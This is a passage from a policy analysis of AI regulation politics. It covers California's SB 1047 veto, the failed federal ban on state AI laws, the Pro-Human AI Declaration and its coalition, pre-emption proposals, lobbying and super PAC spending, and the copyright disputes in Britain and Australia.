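SAG-AFTRA wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in support of the bill, although nothing in it concerned copyright or digital replicas. On 24 September more than a hundred film, television and music figures, including Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams, Shonda Rhimes and Mark Hamill, published a letter urging Newsom to sign it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk also backed the bill. After Wiener accepted some of Anthropic's amendments, the company said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

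OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should deal with frontier risks and that state rules might drive engineers out of California. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and alter, feared they would be liable for what other people did with them. Wiener had partly addressed this concern by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer still controlled. Democratic opponents probably mattered most to a Democratic governor, and they included Nancy Pelosi and eight other members of Congress from California.

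Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his veto message, he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He also wanted the rules to depend on how people used a model, because the bill would have applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions.

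Both objections have some merit, but Wiener had set the threshold high to spare start-ups, and a lower one would have led more of them to oppose the bill. Rules based on use are also poorly suited to the dangers the bill addressed, since nobody planning a cyberattack would declare it as a high-risk use.

### Why the stars did not carry the bill

On 17 September Newsom had visited SAG-AFTRA's offices in Los Angeles to sign two other bills. One made contracts that allow digital replicas unenforceable if they did not describe how the replica would be used and the performer had no lawyer or union to negotiate. The other restricted replicas of dead performers. At a technology conference the same day, he said he worried that SB 1047 would have a chilling effect, particularly on open models. Having signed the two replica bills, he could reject SB 1047 without appearing to ignore Hollywood's concerns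 about AI.

The stars also lacked the standing on this bill that Paul McCartney had on copyright. Actors had no special expertise on whether a small model might be as dangerous as a large one, and well-known scientists disagreed on that question. The letter also came late, a week after Newsom had publicly voiced his doubts and five days before the veto.

The decision also rested with Newsom alone. California's legislature can override a veto with two-thirds of each house, but it had not done so since about 1980, so supporters had no further vote to campaign for. No one can tell from one veto which of these reasons mattered most, and opposition from the industry and Pelosi might have been enough on its own. The campaign wasn't entirely wasted, because Newsom signed a narrower safety law a year later.

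### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives added a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws to a huge tax and spending bill. Supporters of the ban pointed out that state legislators had introduced about a thousand AI bills that year and argued that a start-up could not comply with fifty sets of rules. They have a point, because a model is the same in every state and testing it twice is wasteful. But when federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, which is called pre-emption, it usually replaces them with a federal rule, and this ban did not.

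The Senate could pass the bill by a simple majority only if its provisions affected the budget. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. States that kept regulating AI would lose their share.

By then, 40 attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against the ban, and 260 state legislators from all 50 states followed in early June. At the end of the month, 17 Republican governors asked their party's leaders to drop it. The other opponents had little in common except that each stood to lose state laws under the ban.

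| Opponent | State laws at stake | Protection under the compromise of 29 June |
|---|---|---|
| State officials | Consumer protection, deepfake and automated-decision laws | Some general consumer law |
| Child-safety groups | Laws on chatbots, online safety and sexual images of children | Yes, if not too burdensome for AI |
| Nashville's music industry | Tennessee's ELVIS Act, against unauthorised voice clones | Yes, if not too burdensome for AI |
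| AI safety groups | New York's RAISE Act, which legislators had just passed, and a Californian bill | None |
| Conservative populists, such as Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley | Republican states' laws on social media and children | Partial |

Nashville was strongly attached to the ELVIS Act, which gives people a right over their voice as well as their name and image. Tennessee's governor had signed it in a honky-tonk bar in March 2024, with country musicians looking on. A record label could oppose the ban to keep that law, and a safety group could oppose it to keep the RAISE Act, which requires safety plans from frontier developers. They could campaign together without sharing each other's concerns about voice clones or superintelligence.

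### Marsha Blackburn's change of mind

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, was the politician best placed to speak for several of these groups at once. She had long worked on children's online safety, and she had sponsored the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that would give everyone a right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness. Her vote also mattered. If all 47 senators on the Democratic side voted to remove the ban, only four of the 53 Republicans had to join them, and Hawley had already declared against it.

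On 29 June she and Cruz announced a compromise. The ban would last five years instead of ten, and it would exempt laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses, as long as those laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The compromise would have given the musicians and the child-safety groups much of what they wanted, but it would still have blocked state AI safety laws.

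The compromise lasted about a day. Child-safety advocates and others objected that almost any law on AI places some burden on AI, so a company could challenge an exempted law by calling the burden undue. Blackburn withdrew her support on 30 June, saying the wording could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Early the next morning the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the ban. Even Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against.

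The ban was less unpopular than the margin suggests. A few days earlier it had enough Republican support to stay in the bill, and once Blackburn's defection had doomed it, no senator gained anything by defending it on the record. The compromise also failed because its exemptions were badly written. The groups it favoured seem to have thought their own laws were still in danger, and their public complaints were about children and artists. A better-drafted exemption might well have split them from the safety groups.

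### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Alliances formed against a single clause tend to dissolve after the vote. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, tried to build a lasting one. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, spent months talking to unions, churches and political activists. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, describes a trial meeting in Manhattan and then a gathering of about 90 people at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans, where guests didn't know who else was coming until they arrived. The institute invited no one from the AI industry because its staff had found that company views came to dominate such events. Guests at its 2017 conference on AI principles had included Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis.

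The participants had helped to write the text in earlier workshops and settled it in New Orleans between 26 and 28 January. Agreement came easily. Even the least popular position won the approval of 94 per cent of those present, or all but about five people. Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles under five themes:

- **Keeping humans in charge.** Powerful systems need an off-switch and independent oversight. The principles also repeat the 2025 statement's call for a conditional ban on superintelligence.
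- **Avoiding concentration of power.** There should be no AI monopolies and no bailouts for AI companies, and large changes to work and society need democratic support.
- **Protecting the human experience.** Companies must test chatbots for harms such as suicidal thoughts before release, must not exploit children's emotional attachment, and must label AI content that people could mistake for human work.
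- **Human agency and liberty.** AI systems should not become legal persons, and people should be able to remove their personal data from training sets.
- **Responsibility and accountability for AI companies.** Developers should be liable for defects, and executives should face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm or for banned systems aimed at children.

When the institute published it on 4 March, the endorsers included SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Progressive Democrats of America, PauseAI and ControlAI. Steve Bannon, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and Ed Newton-Rex also signed. No major record label or publishers' association appears on the list.

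The declaration does not mention copyright, licensing or digital replicas. Its closest provisions are the labelling rule and the right to delete personal data, which might cover a recording of an actor's voice but probably not a novel. SAG-AFTRA therefore endorsed the safety groups' main demand, a pause on superintelligence, without a promise of help with its own. The union may have accepted this to gain allies, or may have agreed with the text. Record labels and publishers, which want to sell licences to AI companies, had less reason to join.

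Endorsing it also required little commitment, since signatories agreed only "with the spirit of" the principles. The Project Liberty Institute, which works on technology and democracy, signed with a note that the parts on liability needed more work. The list of signatories overstated some of the support. It at first included the AFL-CIO, America's main union federation, but was later corrected to name the federation's Tech Institute, a separate body. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) observed in April that the safety movement's new allies do not necessarily share its most extreme fears. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House call the Future of Life Institute's work "AI doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

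### What voters thought of the principles

The institute tested the principles on 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February, after the New Orleans meeting and before publication. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements, then rated individual principles (Future of Life Institute, *New Poll*, 2026). Given two overall visions, 80 per cent chose one in which humans stay in charge and companies are accountable for harms, and 10 per cent chose fast development with few rules. Among Kamala Harris's voters, 89 per cent chose the first vision, as did 73 per cent of Donald Trump's. On superintelligence, 69 per cent agreed with the proposed prohibition and 9 per cent disagreed.

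The pairing inflates the gap because the winning statement combined human control with privacy, protection for children and shared power, while the losing one said that markets should decide what works. Voters who wanted strict rules for children's chatbots and light rules for everything else had no option that matched their view. The superintelligence result is more informative because it came from a simple agree-or-disagree question, though people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. Still, fewer than one in seven Trump voters preferred fast development with light rules, so the Republican governors who opposed the federal ban were probably not going against their own voters' views.

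### What the signatories have done since

The most visible attempt to form an organisation from the declaration's mix of people did not last. In March, Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show who had been in New Orleans, appeared at a New York church hall for Humans First, a group that had signed the declaration and brought together Trump supporters and left-wing organisers. A month later the group relaunched as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" led by the Tea Party veteran Amy Kremer, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*.

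Other projects have gone better, though safety groups run most of them. The Future of Life Institute launched an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states, according to *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). In March it agreed to help Florida's government design training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting AI harms. The campaign group Ekō is collecting public signatures for the declaration, with a target of one million. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations and plans to coordinate policy work across states and countries. Its steering committee consists of two technology non-profits, a philanthropic foundation, a consultancy and an AI research institute, with no creative-industry organisation.

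SAG-AFTRA has mostly worked through the labour movement. SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026) reports that in June the union's president, Sean Astin, became a vice-president of the AFL-CIO, whose unions have nearly 15 million members, and that the union's delegates spoke in favour of resolutions on global AI standards and the NO FAKES Act. Global standards are close to what safety groups want, so in this case the union supported a demand like theirs alongside its own.

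### Pre-emption returns

After the 99–1 vote, the industry's allies kept trying to block state AI laws. Republican leaders considered attaching a new ban to the annual defence bill in late 2025, but dropped the idea in early December. On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president cannot abolish state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

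A president can still make state AI laws expensive to defend. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a milder law before any court had ruled. EPIC complained that the new version left out many safety and testing requirements. Other states kept legislating despite the order, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) described in June.

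The bigger test for the alliance was in Congress, where the proposals became narrower and better aimed.

| Proposal | State laws it would block | What others would keep or gain |
|---|---|---|
| House ban, May 2025 | Nearly all AI laws, for ten years | Very little |
| Blackburn and Cruz, June 2025 | Most AI laws, for five years | State laws on child safety and likenesses, with conditions |
| White House package, June 2026 | AI laws, for three years | Federal laws on children's safety, digital replicas and age checks |
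| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | New duties on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports | State laws on minors, AI users and deployers, and general law |
| Lori Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Stronger state laws of every kind |

The White House package was a direct offer to two of the partners. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported on 10 June that Blackburn led the drafting. In return for a three-year block on state AI regulation, Congress would pass age verification, NO FAKES and the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to protect minors from harm. Free-speech groups objected. AI safety groups would have gained nothing and would have had to wait three years for state regulation.

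Whether a performers' union should accept such a trade depends on how much it cares about frontier risk and how likely it is to get NO FAKES anyway. Suppose it values a federal right over replicas at 100, the existing state laws on replicas at 40 and state safety laws at only 5. Accepting the trade is worth 100. Refusing is worth 45, or 105 if NO FAKES later passes without conditions, so the union should refuse only if that is more than about 92 per cent likely. If it values the safety laws at 30, a likelihood above 50 per cent is enough. These numbers are invented, but they show why a union that has signed a declaration might still accept the trade. To refuse, it would have to care a good deal about frontier-risk policy or be confident of winning NO FAKES alone.

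NO FAKES advanced separately that month. An open letter from SAG-AFTRA members supporting the bill gathered 16,000 signatures (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*), and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 18 June (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act*). Progress then slowed, and in late November Bryan Lourd, head of the talent agency CAA, was still pressing Congress to pass the bill while lawmakers argued over free speech (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*). The 2025 version would itself have overridden most newer state laws on replicas, so performers' groups do not object to pre-emption when the federal law suits them.

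The FRONTIER Act divides the partners without offering any of them an inducement. The bill comes from two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, who published a draft with a three-year pre-emption clause in June. A safety group said then that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The bill would stop states from adding duties on developers in the areas that frontier-risk laws cover. Laws protecting minors would survive, and Tennessee's ELVIS Act probably would too. Every group that opposed the 2025 ban, apart from the safety groups, could therefore accept the bill without losing much itself.

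Some groups have refused that option. In July, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), a coalition of more than 240 organisations, asked House Democrats to leave pre-emption out of AI legislation altogether. In September, 28 groups with differing politics asked the White House to publish its AI framework (ARI's *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House to Make AI Framework* (2026)), although groups give up very little by signing a request for openness.

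By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these proposals, so creative groups had not had to choose between their own bill and their allies' laws. They have stayed on friendly terms with the safety groups while pursuing separate protections, which state politicians have been willing to grant. Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, later signed another SAG-AFTRA-backed bill, which requires advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers (Law360's *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'*).

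Democrats take control of the House in January, and Trahan's revision of 19 November would suit the whole alliance better. It would make the federal law a minimum, overriding weaker state laws and leaving stronger ones in force. Each group could again defend its own state laws without giving up anyone else's. But deciding which law is stronger would be difficult. If a state requires an outside audit every two years and the federal law requires a company's own report every six months, a developer could argue that either one protects the public better, and a court would have to choose.

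## Lobbying money and public attention

Technology companies have far more money than record labels, novelists or safety groups. Yet in 2025 they failed to get a federal ban on state AI laws, and in March 2026 British ministers stopped backing the copyright exception that AI developers had wanted in some form. The creative industries were experienced lobbyists with money of their own, so the usual explanation, that a poor side beat a rich one, is only partly true.

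### Meetings with British ministers

Campaigners often say that AI companies and their allies have had over 530 ministerial-level meetings in Britain, 8.7 times as many as everyone else. The original source of these figures, the period they cover and the definition of an ally are unclear, so other counts are safer to use.

*Revealed*, from the investigative newsletter Democracy for Sale, counts 161 meetings between technology companies and ministers or officials in Labour's first six months, just before the government proposed the opt-out. That is about six a week. In 90 of them, ministers met executives from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta or Microsoft. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) uses official records to show that AI-related lobbying of British ministers, Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament rose from 42 contacts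 in 2022 to almost 500 in 2025. In 63 per cent of the 103 Scottish meetings since 2022, lobbyists argued for more AI or more data centres, and in 9 per cent they discussed the risks. The true totals are probably higher, because ministers need not report WhatsApp messages, emails or impromptu calls.

AI companies' access looks less unusual beside that of other industries. A ratio of 8.7 to 1 would mean that AI companies and their allies had about 90 per cent of the meetings. According to Spotlight on Corruption's *Levelling the playing field Appendices* (2025), businesses made up 92.4 per cent of those the Department for Business and Trade met between February 2023 and June 2024, a ratio of about 12 to 1. A business department would be expected to meet businesses, but AI companies were joining a system that already favoured corporate visitors.

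Newspapers also had good access to the government. Inforrm's *Murdoch's puppet show* (2024) reports that Hacked Off, which campaigns for stricter press regulation, counted 534 meetings between the press and the government in the year to September 2023. Campaigners quote nearly the same figure for AI companies. Most of the press meetings probably had nothing to do with copyright, but the publishers who ran the "Make It Fair" covers already knew the people they were criticising.

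Creative companies also lobbied on AI directly. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, met Universal Music Group about AI and copyright in October 2025, and News UK, which owns the Times and the Sun, six days later, according to records published by her department (DSIT, 2026). When her predecessor, Peter Kyle, brought both sides together in July 2025, the official list named five technology companies and about 15 creative and publishing organisations. Transparency International UK's total probably includes meetings like Universal's, so it does not measure the AI industry's lobbying alone.

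### Lobbyists in Washington

The best-known American figure, 3,570 AI lobbyists, comes from Public Citizen, which campaigns for stronger AI regulation. In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal disclosure forms for mentions of AI, driverless vehicles or data centres. They found that 26 per cent of federal lobbyists reported working on at least one of these in 2025, up from 11 per cent in 2022.

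The count of 3,570 lobbyists gives someone who mentioned AI once the same weight as someone who worked on nothing else. Their clients include Walmart and the American Hospital Association, but also Netflix, Comcast and News Corp, which own valuable copyrights, so some of the lobbyists may have been working for the creative side. The search also missed lobbyists who used vaguer terms, such as "energy infrastructure". The imbalance between companies and everyone else is more informative. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 lobbyist-client pairings, compared with 1,094 for unions, universities and advocacy groups.

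Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Bloomberg Government also found that the Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million that year, rivalling the chipmaker Nvidia, and that the songwriters' society ASCAP paid registered lobbyists more than Apple or Anthropic did. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier.

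### Super PACs in the 2026 midterms

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes the August 2025 launch of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that backs candidates who favour the AI industry and opposes those who do not. The table's figures for its funds and its rivals' funds come from Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (February 2026).

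| Group | Main backers | Funds | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among others | $125 million | Light regulation |
| Meta's super PACs | Meta | $65 million | Candidates friendly to the industry |
| Public First Action | Anthropic, among others | $20 million from Anthropic | Stronger regulation |

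Public First Action's full total does not seem to be public, so the industry's advantage was probably smaller than the 9.5 to 1 that these figures imply. Other pro-regulation groups were also spending, including the Future of Life Institute, which had an advertising campaign of up to $8 million.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Manhattan Democratic primary. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores. He lost in June and said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

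Leading the Future then became more cautious. It had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, when it still had tens of millions in hand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. It had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

The industry did poorly in the November elections. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans the AI super PACs backed also lost. Public First called it "a crushing blow". According to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losers and $28.3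 million on the winners. Crypto groups probably supplied most of that money, given how little Leading the Future had spent by late October.

These results don't prove that the money was useless. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about data centres helped Democrats, but it was a good election for Democrats generally, and some Republicans would have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) points out that the super PACs' candidates also won every safe race the groups entered. The money did not decide those races, but the winners may still be grateful for it, and other politicians may have noticed what happened to Bores. It is less clear how Public First's other candidates did, because these tallies concentrate on the races where the industry spent money.

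### What research says about money

Political scientists have studied whether money and organisation decide policy, and their best-known results seem to conflict.

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, studied 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. For each, they estimated the views of middle-income Americans and of affluent Americans, meaning those richer than 90 per cent of the population. They also recorded which major interest groups were on each side and checked whether the government made the change within four years. The government made 18 per cent of the changes that about one in five affluent people supported, and 45 per cent of those that four in five supported. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, middle-income support made almost no difference.

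The main criticism is that the two income groups usually agreed, which makes their influence hard to separate. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien re-examined the data and found that the groups' majorities disagreed on only 185 of the questions. The affluent got their way on 53 per cent of those. The data also cover only issues that pollsters chose to ask about, so the study provides little evidence about rules too obscure for a poll.

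*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) followed a random sample of 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington. The study tracked each issue for up to four years and drew on interviews with more than 300 people involved. About 60 per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy, and differences in resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure. One reason is that rich and poor groups often lobby on the same side, as Universal and individual songwriters did, so resources are more evenly divided between the two sides than among the groups themselves.

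Critics reply that existing law already reflects earlier lobbying. An industry that got the rules it wanted 20 years ago only has to defend them now, so comparing this year's spending with this year's rule changes would not reveal its power.

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) offers a way to reconcile these findings. It traces how rules on hostile takeovers developed in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, using press coverage to gauge public attention. Few voters cared about these rules, which generally ended up close to what senior managers wanted, whichever party governed. Politicians relied on managers' expertise, and much of the work took place in committees that managers' representatives joined or ran. Managers did worse on executive pay, which voters did care about. Culpepper argues that money and expertise have the most influence when voters pay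 little attention, because politicians can then side with business without losing support.

Culpepper's evidence consists of case histories from four countries, so there is no single number to compare with the other two studies. Public attention is also partly a result of lobbying. A powerful industry can keep an issue out of the news, and an issue may get attention only because another powerful group wants it to, as the newspapers did in Britain. Culpepper later argued, with Kathleen Thelen, that consumers who depend on a technology platform may defend it when politicians threaten it. More than a billion people now use AI chatbots, so a prominent public debate about AI would not necessarily hurt AI companies.

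### Loud decisions and quiet details

Britain's copyright dispute fits Culpepper's argument fairly well. Ministers chose the opt-out when technology companies were visiting them every week and few voters had heard of text and data mining. They dropped it after newspapers and musicians had made it widely known. They are still considering the disclosure duty, which is harder to turn into front-page news.

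Besides publicity, the creative side had the advantage that its trade bodies had private access to ministers and were defending existing law, which is easier than changing it. One dispute is not enough to determine which of these mattered most.

Frontier-risk policy depends even more on details that few voters would follow. If a lobbyist had gotten the training threshold in California's SB 1047 raised from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, the bill would have exempted models trained with up to ten times as much computation, and hardly any of its celebrity supporters would have noticed.

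*Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch group critical of corporate power, describes how the largest technology companies failed to stop two major EU laws on online platforms, passed in 2022, but won concessions in the text. The European Parliament had considered banning adverts that rely on tracking users, but the final law did not include a full ban. The companies then fought over how officials applied the laws. On AI, 37 of the 56 members of the expert group that advised the European Commission in 2018 represented the technology industry. The resulting AI Act left much of the detail to private standard-setting bodies, which industry often dominates.

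Safety advocates are better equipped for such work than for marches. As Transformer reports, they helped get testing and transparency requirements into the AI Act, and Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited staff from leading AI companies. Such gains can be fragile. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had required developers to share safety information, and no large constituency stood to lose money from the repeal. Safety groups would also need donors willing to pay for years of work on dull rules after press coverage fades.

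### A divided industry and the charge of capture

AI developers disagreed about how wide a copyright exception should be, but none of the largest campaigned against having one. On rules for frontier AI, they are backing opposite sides, with Anthropic funding Public First and Brockman funding Leading the Future. This split helps safety advocates, because when one company says it can comply with a rule, rivals find it harder to claim that compliance is impossible. Companies that signed music licences helped the creative campaigns in the same way.

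It also invites accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often want regulation because it keeps out competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

The worry that safety rules hurt start-ups is reasonable, because many compliance costs are the same whatever a company's size. Suppose an annual safety audit costs $2 million. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02 per cent of it on the audit, and a start-up with $20 million would spend 10 per cent. A law could avoid this by exempting smaller companies. California's 2025 frontier law, which Anthropic supported, keeps its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million,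 which makes it unlikely that the aim was to crush start-ups. Companies may still support a mild law to prevent a strict one.

Capture can also work through personal ties to industry. Matt Clifford, who wrote the British government's AI plan of January 2025, has since joined Anthropic. *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (Darling, 2026) criticised the move as a loss to the British start-ups he was meant to champion. Clifford's investment firm already had stakes in at least eight companies involved in the Startup Coalition, according to Democracy for Sale. The coalition, which big technology companies help fund, lobbied for the copyright exception. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* lists such moves between government and industry among the ways companies weaken oversight, along with lobbying, donations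 and retaliation against whistleblowers.

Critics can accuse a developer of greed if it opposes regulation and of regulatory capture if it supports regulation, so its position alone is weak evidence of whether a rule is good. More useful questions are who would bear the rule's costs, who would write the tests, and whether the regulator could act against the company that lobbied for it. Safety groups that take a developer's money will be accused of capture however strong their bills are on these points. They could rebut the accusation most convincingly by campaigning for a rule that their donor opposes.

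## Why blocking a change is easier than passing a law

The creative campaigns also had the advantage of mostly defending existing law in Britain and Australia, while most frontier-risk policy needs a new law. If the British Parliament does nothing, copying a novel without a licence stays unlawful, but training a frontier model stays lawful. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes British AI law as patchy. Many regulators cover parts of it, nobody coordinates them, and developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems.

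The British creative campaign is a useful test because it tried both to block a change and to pass a law. The same organisations, backed by the same newspapers and celebrities, stopped the opt-out but failed to get a disclosure duty. Money and fame can't explain the difference, because the campaign had the same amount of both each time. The comparison isn't perfect, though, because the opt-out was easier to explain to the public.

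### A bill's chances over five stages

A new law has to survive several decisions, and its opponents need to win only one. Suppose a bill must get through five stages, such as a committee, a vote in each house, an agreement between the houses and a signature. If it has a 70 per cent chance at each stage and the stages are independent, it passes with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. Its opponents win about 83 per cent of the time, even though its supporters are more likely to win at every stage.

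In practice, a bill that passes one stage is more likely to pass the next, because it usually has something, such as a popular subject or the support of party leaders, that helps at both. The table shows how much this matters. Every row uses the same average chance of passing a stage, 70 per cent.

| How the five stages are related | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Independent, with a 70% chance at each | 17% |
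| Half of all bills are popular (95% at each stage) and half are unpopular (45%) | 40% |
| The same people effectively decide all five stages at once | 70% |
| Each success alarms more opponents, so the chance falls from 90% to 50% in equal steps | 15% |

In the second row, a bill that has passed four stages is almost certainly popular and has about a 93 per cent chance of passing the fifth. The simple calculation therefore exaggerates the opponents' advantage for most bills. California's SB 1047 looks more like the last row, because it passed both houses and attracted powerful opponents such as Nancy Pelosi before the governor vetoed it.

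Britain is closer to the third row. A government with a majority can pass nearly any bill it wants, so the hard decision for ministers is which bills to introduce. They have never put Labour's promised AI bill to a vote. Passing a bill is much harder in Congress. Its members introduced about 19,000 bills and resolutions in 2023 and 2024, and fewer than 300 became law, although members introduce many bills only to make a point.

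A sponsor can improve a bill's odds by cutting the provisions that provoke the most opposition. If a bill must pass five independent stages, raising its chance at each from 70 to 90 per cent raises its overall chance of passing from 17 to 59 per cent. If supporters value the full bill at 100 and the weakened one at 50, the expected value is about 17 for the full bill and about 30 for the weakened one, so accepting a weaker bill can be the better choice.

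### Proposals that came back

A campaign that blocks a change has to be ready to block it again. If a proposal has a 17 per cent chance of succeeding on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in four independent attempts is just over half.

In Britain, the second attempt came 22 months after ministers dropped the first. A Conservative government announced a copyright exception for any purpose, with no opt-out, in June 2022. Musicians and publishers objected, and in February 2023 the science minister, George Freeman, told MPs that the government would not go ahead. Officials then tried and failed to get AI companies and rightsholders to agree on a voluntary code. Labour won the election of July 2024, and that December its ministers proposed an exception with an opt-out.

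Australian creators have been through this more often. A law reform body recommended American-style fair use in a report published in 2014, and the Productivity Commission recommended it again in 2016, but governments did not adopt it either time. In August 2025 the commission raised the idea of an exception for AI training. Rowland ruled that out in October, in *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, but said in the same announcement that the government was consulting on other changes to copyright law. According to Information Age's *Govt rules out AI copyright exemption for tech giants*, these included a paid licensing regime.

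The proposals have become milder with each round. Britain's second version added an opt-out that the first lacked, and Australia's latest would require some payment from AI companies. Creators have therefore gained something each time they blocked a proposal, even though none of these wins was final.

Other governments have retreated too. The Digital Creators Coalition lists Chile, Colombia and Hong Kong, along with Britain, as places that considered weakening copyright for AI training and then declined. The list comes from a lobby group with a point to make, but several places with broad exceptions, including Japan, Singapore and the EU, adopted them before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when few musicians had reason to pay attention.

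### Australia's new proposal and "Not AI's to Take"

*Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by July 2026 AI companies including Anthropic were holding out the prospect of billions in data-centre investment while seeking permission to train on Australian works. It also reported a split in the governing Labor Party. Two days later, Prime Minister Albanese made his promise about artists' control, which *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (AdNews, 2026) treated as a firm rejection of the companies' demands.

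On 15 September an independent senator, David Pocock, tabled screenshots of a confidential government paper called *AI on Australian Terms*. Williams (2026), in *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed*, described its two options:

- **Deals with enough rightsholders.** Once a developer had signed paid deals with enough rights companies, it could train on any other Australian work that the owner had not protected.
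- **Deals with collecting societies.** A society could license the works of its members and also those of non-members in the same industry. Lawyers call this extended collective licensing.

Under both options, creators who wanted to keep their work out would have to "digitally protect" it. The opposition's legal spokeswoman, Michaelia Cash, called the plan "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". That is a fair description of the first option, at least for a photographer who has no deal with a developer. It fits the second less well, because extended licensing schemes normally have to pay non-members.

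Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photographers' society has 2,000 members and licenses the work of all 20,000 photographers in the country for A$10 million a year. An equal split would give each photographer A$500. A photographer whom no AI company would have approached gains A$500, but one who could have sold a licence for A$5,000 ends up A$4,500 worse off unless they opt out in time. The society also has to find the 18,000 non-members and pay them A$9 million, and somebody has to decide what happens to the money owed to those it cannot find.

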